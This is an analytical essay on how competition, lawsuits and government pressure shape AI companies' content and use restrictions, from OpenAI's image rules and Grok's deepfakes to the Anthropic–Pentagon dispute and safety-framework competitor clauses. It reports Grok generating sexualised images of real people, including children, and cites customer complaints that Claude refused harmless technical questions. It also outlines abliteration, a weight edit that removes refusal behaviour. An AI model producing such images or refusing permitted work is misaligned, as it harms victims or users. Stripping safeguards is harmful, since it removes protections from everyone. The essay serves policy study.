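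*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes texts from the same year. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, feared that the company was not going far enough with open releases "to really hurt stability" (Stability AI). Murati wanted to bring OpenAI's technology to more developers but objected to rushing something out within weeks in response to a similar model that Stability AI was about to publish.

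None of these messages mentions faces or DALL-E's waitlist, so the link between Stable Diffusion and the September changes still rests on timing. It is stronger than most such links, because OpenAI's leaders worried enough about Stable Diffusion to consider changing their policy on open releases. Even so, OpenAI published no open-weight language model until August 2025. Keeping the weights closed also protected its income, which may be why that restriction lasted much longer than the waitlist.

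OpenAI's written rules remained stricter than its enforcement. They still banned users from uploading pictures of people without their consent, but The Washington Post's reporter uploaded and edited well-known photographs of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose faces should have triggered a warning.

### OpenAI's image rules in 2025

OpenAI loosened its image rules again in March 2025, when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT. The generator could make photorealistic pictures and alter photographs users supplied, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). ChatGPT could now depict public figures unless they opted out. It could also show hate symbols in some educational or cultural contexts.

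Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the changes in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Jang argued that employees of AI companies should not decide what other people may create, and that broad refusals feel safe to the people who write them but prevent jokes, lessons and ideas that nobody then sees. The old model had refused requests such as to make a person in a picture look heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive. Jang expected some people to accuse OpenAI of lowering its standards and replied that better technical controls had made more precise rules possible.

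The refused requests support the explanation that the old rules were excessive, although Jang gave no figure for how often the model refused harmless requests. The argument about lost benefits is weaker for pictures of real people, because the user gets the benefit while the person in the picture bears most of the risk. An opt-out list protects only people who know it exists.

The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have felt pressure from xAI, Musk's AI company, which restricted images less. Jang mentioned no rival, so this is another case where the link to competition is only inferred from timing, here by the outlet itself.

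### Grok's images of real people

xAI used its looser rules as a selling point. In August 2025 it gave Grok's image tool a "spicy" mode that could produce nudity. Grok is therefore an example of the permissive rival, and its history shows what can make such a company adopt restrictions.

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could post a photograph of someone and tell Grok in a few words to undress them. Some of the people photographed were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated this number from a sample of Grok's pictures, so "at least" is too confident.

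X first warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, in a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In mid-January, after an international outcry and while Ofcom was investigating, X said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. During the same weeks, Apple was privately demanding changes. The new limits left gaps, and in June an investigation found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

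X limited the tool only once regulators and a business partner could penalize the company for the harm, which fits the economic models' prediction about restrictions that protect outsiders. It is unclear from the order of events which of them mattered most.

Regulators have since tried to make such limits compulsory for all companies. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect at the start of December. The ban will protect companies that obey it from laxer competitors only if the authorities enforce it against those competitors too.

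Vergnolle doubts that Europe mainly needs new rules. The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to deal with systemic risks, and Vergnolle regards the European Commission's investigation of Grok as a test of whether the Commission can enforce that duty. The British investigation has also been slow. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates in October, nine months after opening it.

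### Sexual conversations with chatbots

A sexual conversation with a chatbot usually involves no third person, and the user wants it. The economic models therefore predict that competition will weaken restrictions on these conversations more easily than rules against spam. Two companies' decisions only partly support this prediction.

Replika, a companion app, offered erotic role-play to paying subscribers. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. That month the app began to refuse sexual conversations in Italy and other countries. Users who had grown attached to their companions were distressed, and many complained. In March the company restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February 1.

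Replika loosened its new restriction only for existing customers, who were the most likely to cancel because of it. It seems to have been responding to the anger of paying users, which would have cost it money even if it had no competitors.

OpenAI planned to loosen its rules more broadly. On October 14, 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT out of concern for users' mental health and now had better tools for handling such problems. OpenAI did not release the feature in December, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely.

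xAI had been offering a flirtatious animated companion since July 2025, so OpenAI faced a permissive rival both when it announced the plan and when it shelved it. A timing link could therefore explain the announcement but not the retreat. Checking ages was one obvious difficulty, because a system that guesses who is an adult will let some teenagers through.

### Stricter rules for teenagers

Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, was popular with teenagers. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Other families sued later. On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25.

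Character.AI said regulators had asked what teenagers might encounter in such chats. The US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, and two senators had introduced a bill to ban them for minors the day before the announcement. But no federal law required the company's ban yet, and Character.AI was giving up teenage users who could still talk freely to its competitors' chatbots.

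The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. The ban may have reduced its income, but the lawsuits were also a burden, and its founders had left for Google in 2024. The bankruptcy therefore does not show that a company cannot afford to protect teenagers.

OpenAI also tightened its rules after the death of a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. The teenager's parents sued the company in August 2025, and it introduced parental controls the following month. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes further limits, which the company announced on October 30, 2026. ChatGPT will no longer give teenagers practical details about weapons or security systems, even if they seem to be asking innocently. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

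These limits depend on OpenAI's estimate of a user's age, which it bases on signals such as behaviour and keeps updating. If the system mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult can prove their age through an outside company. Teenagers have little reason to report the opposite mistake, so a company that relied on complaints to find errors would hear mostly about adults mistaken for teenagers and might make the system too lenient.

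Age checks let a company loosen a rule for adults while tightening it for children. In March 2025, OpenAI loosened its image rules for adults but kept stricter limits for users under 18, and its plan for erotica relied on the same division. This makes it hard to describe the company as simply becoming laxer or stricter.

Lawsuits explain the stricter rules for teenagers better than competition does, since teenagers can switch chatbots too. A death gives the family a reason to sue and politicians a reason to act, and a company that already knows about the danger may find it harder to defend itself after another death. Regulators were pressing Character.AI while the families' cases were under way, so the effects of the lawsuits and the regulatory pressure cannot be measured separately.

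### When anyone can remove the safeguards

A developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but people with a copy can undo that training. Abliteration, the startup that altered GLM-5.3, uses a method called orthogonalization. Engineers compare the model's internal activity when it refuses requests with its activity when it answers them, and look for a consistent difference. They then change the weights so that the model can no longer produce the pattern associated with refusal. The company says this leaves the model's reasoning and coding abilities unchanged.

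This weakens the case for restrictions at companies that keep their weights closed. That case then depends on *marginal risk*, the risk that a product adds to what already exists. If everyone ChatGPT refused went straight to an altered model and got the same answer, the only effect of refusing would be that OpenAI lost customers.

How many people would switch to an open model depends on who they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 users want an undressed picture of a classmate, and 50 of them would install and run an open model if their usual app refused. The app's rule prevents 950 attempts. If 100 professional hackers want help with an attack and 90 would switch, the same kind of rule prevents only ten. The rule against undressing people is much more useful, even though an open alternative exists in both cases.

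Grok offers some evidence that convenience matters. Stable Diffusion had made it possible to create sexual images of real people privately since August 2022, yet Grok's lack of restrictions still did harm more than three years later. Grok users needed only a photograph and a short prompt, and the results appeared on a large social network where the victim's acquaintances could see them. An image that a classmate makes at home has no audience until someone shares it. Nobody knows how many similar images people had made with open models, so it is uncertain how much difference Grok's convenience made.

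Refusals can also protect users who are not trying to get around them. A teenager who becomes suicidal during a conversation with ChatGPT was not looking for a chatbot with lax rules and may never have heard of altered models, so the existence of an open alternative hardly reduces the value of a safeguard in that case.

With its October limits, OpenAI partly rejects the argument that a restriction is pointless if the material is available elsewhere. ChatGPT will give users of any age less detail about past mass attacks, even when they could find the same detail online. It will not reconstruct an attack, and it can end a conversation if someone seems fixated on violence. OpenAI also made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It could not have noticed those users if they had been running a model on their own computers.

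The argument is stronger for requests from skilled people doing legitimate work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology, as Wright reported. Abliteration advertises its model for security testing that others decline, so it competes for those customers. A closed provider can respond by refusing more accurately or by giving verified professionals more access. Either may keep these customers without removing the safeguard for everyone else.

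Even Abliteration has kept some limits. A spokesperson told Wright that its models will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, and that they cannot generate images or video. But these limits apply only to Abliteration's customers. Someone with the original GLM-5.3 weights and enough skill could use the same method without adopting them.

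## Limits on police and military use of AI

When a company refuses a police or military contract, the work tends to go to a competitor whose name becomes public, often along with the price. This makes these cases easier for outsiders to follow than the movements of chatbot users. Several large companies also had similar limits at the same time, so researchers can compare those that relaxed them with those that kept them. Unlike an ordinary customer, a government can punish a supplier as well as take its business elsewhere.

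### Face recognition for the police

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies restricted face recognition within four days. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software. Amazon barred police from using its service, Rekognition, for a year to give Congress time to pass rules. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law regulated it.

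The decisions cost the companies very little. CNBC reported that face recognition had not brought IBM significant revenue, and Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to American police departments. Amazon did not publish what police paid it. The Washington Post reported that its best-known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, paid about $7 a month for its searches. At that price, a thousand customers would have paid Amazon $84,000 a year, while its total revenue in 2020 was $386 billion.

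Police could still buy the technology from specialist suppliers. One of them, Clearview AI, matches faces against billions of photos it has collected from websites. It claimed more than 600 law enforcement agencies as users in January 2020 and more than 3,100 about two years later. Clearview was already growing before the three companies acted, so their decisions left it with fewer potential competitors but did not create its market. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned at the time that responsible companies might be giving up the business to those unwilling to take a stand.

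Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021, and in 2024 Microsoft added a similar ban to the terms of its cloud service for OpenAI's models. Both limits were still in place in 2025, and Congress had not passed the law the companies were waiting for. IBM's limit was narrower than it first sounded. In 2023 it signed a contract worth about £55 million with Britain's Home Office for a system that matches fingerprints and face photos for police and immigration officers. IBM said this was not mass surveillance and did not conflict with its 2020 statement, which had ruled out only "general purpose" products.

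Amazon's and Microsoft's limits therefore lasted through several years of growth by a laxer rival, but so little money was at stake that this is weak evidence about whether restrictions survive competition. Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, had more to gain from face recognition. It put the feature on hold in 2019 on the advice of its ethics board, then began a trial with police in Edmonton, Canada, in December 2025.

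The bans also protected fewer people than the publicity suggested. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false match by another supplier's software, so none of the three companies' decisions would have prevented his arrest.

### Military rules since 2018

Military contracts are worth far more than police contracts. Project Maven, which the US Defense Department started in 2017, used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's involvement, and in June 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract. According to internal emails obtained by reporters, the work was worth about $15 million at first, and Google hoped it would later be worth $250 million. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of it. In 2024 Palantir won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later the department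 raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion.

Google's withdrawal was the last major tightening for several years. The changes since 2024 have mostly gone the other way:

| Date | Change | Reason given | Rival named |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google leaves Maven and pledges not to build AI for weapons | New ethical principles, after staff protests | None |
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its ban on "military and warfare" uses but still bans developing weapons | Clearer rules, and "national security use cases that align with our mission" | None |
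| June 2024 | Anthropic exempts selected government agencies from some limits, for example to analyse foreign intelligence | Rules should fit an agency's mission and legal powers | None |
| November 2024 | Meta lets US agencies and defence contractors use its open-weight Llama models | American open models should succeed over foreign ones | China |
| February 2025 | Google removes its pledge on weapons and surveillance | "A global competition taking place for AI leadership" | No company or country |
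| February 2026 | OpenAI accepts "all lawful purposes" on classified networks, with some stated limits | The military needs strong AI against "potential adversaries" | No company or country |
| May 2026 | Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others agree to "lawful operational use" | The department wanted several suppliers | Anthropic, indirectly, by the department |

No company said it was losing contracts to a commercial rival. Meta named China, but the Pentagon was not going to buy its AI from a Chinese company, so Meta's argument was mainly about national strength. Meta also had a commercial interest in persuading developers elsewhere to choose Llama over Chinese models. Its ban on military use had not stopped researchers with ties to the Chinese army, who had already described a tool they built on an earlier version of Llama. The ban therefore put anyone who respected Meta's licence at a disadvantage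 to those who ignored it.

OpenAI's decision came ten months before the 2024 election and Meta's came the day before it, so the change of president cannot explain either. Google removed its pledge two weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration, so politics may have mattered more there. By then OpenAI and Meta had loosened their rules and were seeking the same government customers, which also makes the timing consistent with competition. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026).

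### Work that the pledges allowed

Google took on military work even while its pledge was in force. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its defence ministry. Google said the contract was not aimed at sensitive military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Employees who protested argued that ordinary computing services can support a war without being weapons. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people over the protests.

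In September 2025, Microsoft enforced its ban on mass surveillance of civilians by cutting off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. According to The Guardian, the unit planned to move the data to Amazon, which could allow the surveillance to continue.

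### Anthropic's two limits

The fullest record of a company resisting a military customer comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reconstructed the negotiations in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

Anthropic had already loosened many rules for the department. By January 2026 the department could use Anthropic's model, Claude, for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms that applied to the department still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. The surveillance ban did not protect people in other countries. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing either ban, because it could not see what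 the department asked Claude to do.

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

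On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term into every AI contract. The order capped the restrictions any supplier could keep, whereas an app store sets a minimum standard.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. That same month, Anthropic loosened its safety framework and cited competitors as a reason.

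On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The government argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a private supplier should not add its own conditions.

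### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). OpenAI said it had the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It also said it opposed Anthropic's designation and had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company.

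The contract wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is weaker than that description. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars using the AI to independently direct autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI said the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes could not weaken the protections.

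Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass domestic surveillance "misleading at best". On March 2, OpenAI added a ban on deliberately monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, and said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. A few days later, The Intercept (2026) still objected that OpenAI had offered no proof its limits would hold.

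OpenAI has one advantage over Anthropic's earlier arrangement, because it can check for forbidden uses and block them. It runs the models on its own cloud system, with its own filters and security-cleared staff. Anthropic had stricter terms but had to trust the department to follow them. OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they do not run on the weapons themselves. That argument is less convincing for a weapon that stays connected to a data centre.

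On May 1 the department announced agreements for classified work with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies had accepted "any lawful use", the standard Anthropic had resisted, according to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald.

### Two courts, two explanations

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had designated it under two different laws. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the other designation. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war, as Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. The remaining designation stopped contractors from using Anthropic's models on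 defence contracts, according to MeriTalk.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. The department had worked with the same two limits for two years, had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance and had not called it a risk until the dispute became public. The day after Hegseth formally designated the company, one of his under secretaries wrote to Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin also found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

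The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on September 25, by two votes to one. The majority pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed.

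Lin had considered similar evidence and found it weak. Health officials ran into refusals because they were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The doubts about the operation came from one executive's comment to a contractor, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

The judges disagreed partly because they were applying different laws. The law before Lin concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, while the law before the appeals court covers "any person". They also disagreed about why the department acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the appeals court majority, which noted that the department continued to negotiate after Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on military AI, and acted only once Anthropic had refused the contract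 term. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not decide that question because she thought the law did not authorise the designation.

If Lin is right, Anthropic might have lost only the department's business had it refused quietly, but if the majority is right, the refusal alone was enough to bring on the designation. Under either ruling, a company that sets a similar limit can still lose its contract, since Lin agreed that the department may choose its suppliers.

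On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would take the case.

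### Pressure from rivals and from the customer

Hegseth's remark about other vendors is a documented link to competition, although it came from the customer, not the company under pressure. Rivals made his threat credible. Of the department's original AI partners, only Anthropic had a model in use for classified work when the dispute began. Nine weeks after the deadline, eight other companies had signed up. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, said the department had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". The department might have added suppliers anyway. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that the expansion was "long overdue" because different models have different strengths.

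Ordinary competition would have cost Anthropic a contract worth at most $200 million over two years, plus some sales to defence contractors. Amodei seems to have been ready to accept such a loss. But Anthropic told Lin's court that the government's full set of sanctions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most the contract could have paid in a year. Lin blocked the broadest measures, so the actual loss should be smaller, but Anthropic still says the designation has cost it billions, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

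Google in 2018 faced only the loss of a contract it could easily afford to lose, and its own employees were demanding the withdrawal. Anthropic kept its limits under much heavier pressure, but it was also unusually able to bear the cost. The Next Web put Anthropic's value at $900 billion in May despite the exclusion. Its technology was also hard to replace. In April, while the department was still calling Anthropic a risk, the NSA and NASA were reportedly starting to use its new Mythos model. A smaller company with a more ordinary product would have found it harder to refuse.

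In both cases the company kept its rule and the military found another supplier. Anthropic's limits no longer restrain the department's classified work, which is now subject to the terms its rivals accepted. The public dispute may have improved those terms slightly. OpenAI felt the need to claim the same limits as Anthropic and strengthened its surveillance clause within three days. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

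## Frontier AI safety frameworks and their clauses about competitors

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its limits on military use. Anthropic refused. But in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published the day of the ultimatum, the company gave up a promise that many people had thought was binding, citing its competitors' behaviour as a reason.

A *safety framework* is a document in which an AI developer says which dangerous capabilities it will look for in its models and which safeguards it will require if it finds them. For example, if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer might have to block requests for that help and protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief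 for the London research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that thirteen organisations had one by October 2025. At least six of these frameworks referred in some way to competitors' models.

A *competitor clause* is a passage that makes a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Social networks and search engines rarely announced in advance when they would loosen a rule, so these clauses are unusually direct evidence of how companies think about rivals. They don't show whether the companies will act on them.

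### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and committed the company to pause development if a model was about to need a level that the company could not yet provide. The policy allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

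The October 2024 version had a much broader exception. It applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, on the grounds that the extra risk from its models "would be small". If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic put this exception in a footnote, and its summary of the update said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

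The February 2026 version reversed the starting point, as Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a later GovAI analysis, point out:

| Version | Starting point | How competitors can change it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Full safeguards or a pause | Weaker safeguards in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Full safeguards or a pause | Weaker safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
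| February 2026 | Roughly the current safeguards | Stronger safeguards if capable rivals are careful or Anthropic has a clear lead |

The reversal matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. Under the 2024 text, Anthropic would have kept its safeguards high until it had grounds to think that a rival was careless, whereas the new text requires it to do more only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful.

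Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. This is firmer than the old policy, whose exception covered every safeguard. But Anthropic had previously presented protection against states that try to steal model weights as something it would do alone, and now only recommends it for the industry.

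Anthropic has also loosened its policy for reasons apparently unrelated to competitors. On May 14, 2025, it shortened the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The earlier text explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the overall risk. It activated ASL-3 for the first time eight days later, so the approaching deadline is a more likely explanation than pressure from a rival.

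By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. It gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports. Instead of sharing unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance, it now promises them to at least 200 employees.

One revision changed the threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons. Under the February version, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped a team of experts cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The May version requires only damage comparable to COVID-19, but it requires more of the model, which must be able to replace scarce specialists. Changes like this can delay or bring forward a safeguard even when the safeguard's wording stays the same, so they need as much attention as the competitor clauses.

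### The three situations in Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, lists three situations in which competitors affect what the company will do:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
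| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research done by AI seems to have doubled the pace of progress. The two commitments to delay do not apply to weaker models, including some that could be dangerous in other ways.

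Neither of Anthropic's two commitments applies in a close race with one careless competitor. The first would not apply because Anthropic would have no lead, and the second would not apply because one competitor was careless. Companies are under the most pressure to neglect safety in this situation. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to the company at the time. The first commitment resembles the leading team's behaviour in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, where safety also depends on the size of the lead.

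Anthropic can still defend a release by pointing to the risk that other companies' models already pose. It must then publish a comparison with those companies, explain how the comparison affected its decision and describe what it did to promote regulation. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the Trust must approve the risk report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy. These requirements make the argument harder to use quietly, although all the approvers are part of Anthropic's own governance.

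### Other developers' clauses

OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, had no competitor clause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, appeared on April 15, 2025. It sets safeguards for models with "High" and "Critical" capabilities, and it allows OpenAI to lower them if another developer has produced such a model without comparable ones. The clause comes with these conditions:

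- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed what the other developer has done.
- It judges that loosening would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to prove this.

The clause drew criticism immediately. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's short version, "we may adjust our requirements", which omits the conditions. With those conditions, OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's from 2024, which Anthropic could have invoked when a rival was merely on track to pass a threshold, and which did not require Anthropic to remain safer than that rival.

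Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, did not mention competitors' models. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower version, under which it may lower the security around a model's weights if publicly available models with weaker security can do much the same things.

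The narrower clause is easier to defend because a thief gains little by stealing weights if an equally capable model can be downloaded for free. Williams and colleagues read the EU's code of practice for AI developers as allowing this comparison for security measures, at least with open models. They are less sure that it allows the same reasoning for safeguards against harmful use.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools people already have, including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model gives help beyond "publicly available research or existing tools", which could include competitors' models. Meta's definition goes furthest, because a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model".

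### The marginal-risk argument and its critics

All of these clauses rest on the marginal-risk argument, that a refusal protects nobody if a rival's equally good model will answer. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitive and that marginal risk is generally sensible to measure. A company can compare its model with internet search, models from 2023 or its own previous model. But they object to using competitors' current models as the standard. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company convincing a regulator that it could lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

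A company that wants to use the argument first has to know what the rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established whether the model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards. A rival may look more dangerous than it is if it exaggerates its model's abilities in public or keeps some safeguards secret. A company that would save money by loosening its safeguards also has a reason to believe the worst about its competitors.

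Even with perfect information, the argument works only for some kinds of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list conditions under which a company could loosen its safeguards without adding risk. Criminals would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The last condition is unlikely to hold, because one model may be good at a step that the other does badly.

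The number of accidents a model causes depends on how many people use it. Suppose a chatbot without a certain safeguard gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million each year. If a rival with 100 million users lacks the safeguard, about 100 people a year receive such advice. If a second company with 100 million users drops the same safeguard, another 100 people a year receive it. They would not have asked the rival's chatbot, so its lack of the safeguard would not have affected them.

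Risks from models that escape human control add up in a similar way. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such a loss of control. A second model like it would roughly double the risk. If six companies each released one and the risks were independent, the total would be about 5.9%, yet each company could truthfully say it had added no more than one percentage point. Williams and colleagues fear that the total would rise unnoticed unless a regulator or some other body tracked it.

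Courts may not accept the argument either. Williams and colleagues compare AI developers to five asbestos mines that employed the same worker. Working at any two of the mines would have caused the worker's fatal disease. Each mine's operator could say that the worker would have died anyway, yet courts in some countries would hold all five liable. A company that adopted a safeguard and later dropped it would also struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm.

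### How two developers can cite each other

Under Meta's definition, this could happen even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose companies A and B both have models that could help someone start an epidemic, and both use Meta's test. A can say that the epidemic could occur without its model, because B's model would be enough. B can say the same about A's. So neither model counts as critical, although the epidemic could not happen if both companies withheld their models. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice, so Meta may well avoid this result.

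OpenAI's requirement to remain safer than the rival should prevent companies from repeatedly loosening their safeguards in response to each other, but only if they measure each other's safeguards correctly. Suppose companies A and B both have safeguards at level 8 on an invented ten-point scale, and each may drop to one level above a laxer rival. If they measure accurately, neither can loosen, because neither is laxer than the other.

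Now suppose each company underestimates the other by two levels because it cannot see all of the other's safeguards. A thinks B is at 6, so A drops to 7. B thinks A is at 5 and drops to 6. A then thinks B is at 4 and drops to 5, and B then drops to 4. In four steps they lose about half of their protection, and at each step the company that loosens believes it is still the safer one.

OpenAI's other conditions could interrupt this. If A has to announce its change and publish the evidence, B can reply that A has misjudged B. But B would have to reveal safeguards it may prefer to keep secret from attackers and competitors.

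### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic's main defence is that one careful company cannot control the total risk. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The company wrote in February that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, and the sentence was still there in July. This is a documented link between competition and the loosening of a written commitment, although Anthropic was responding to pressure it expected and had not yet faced.

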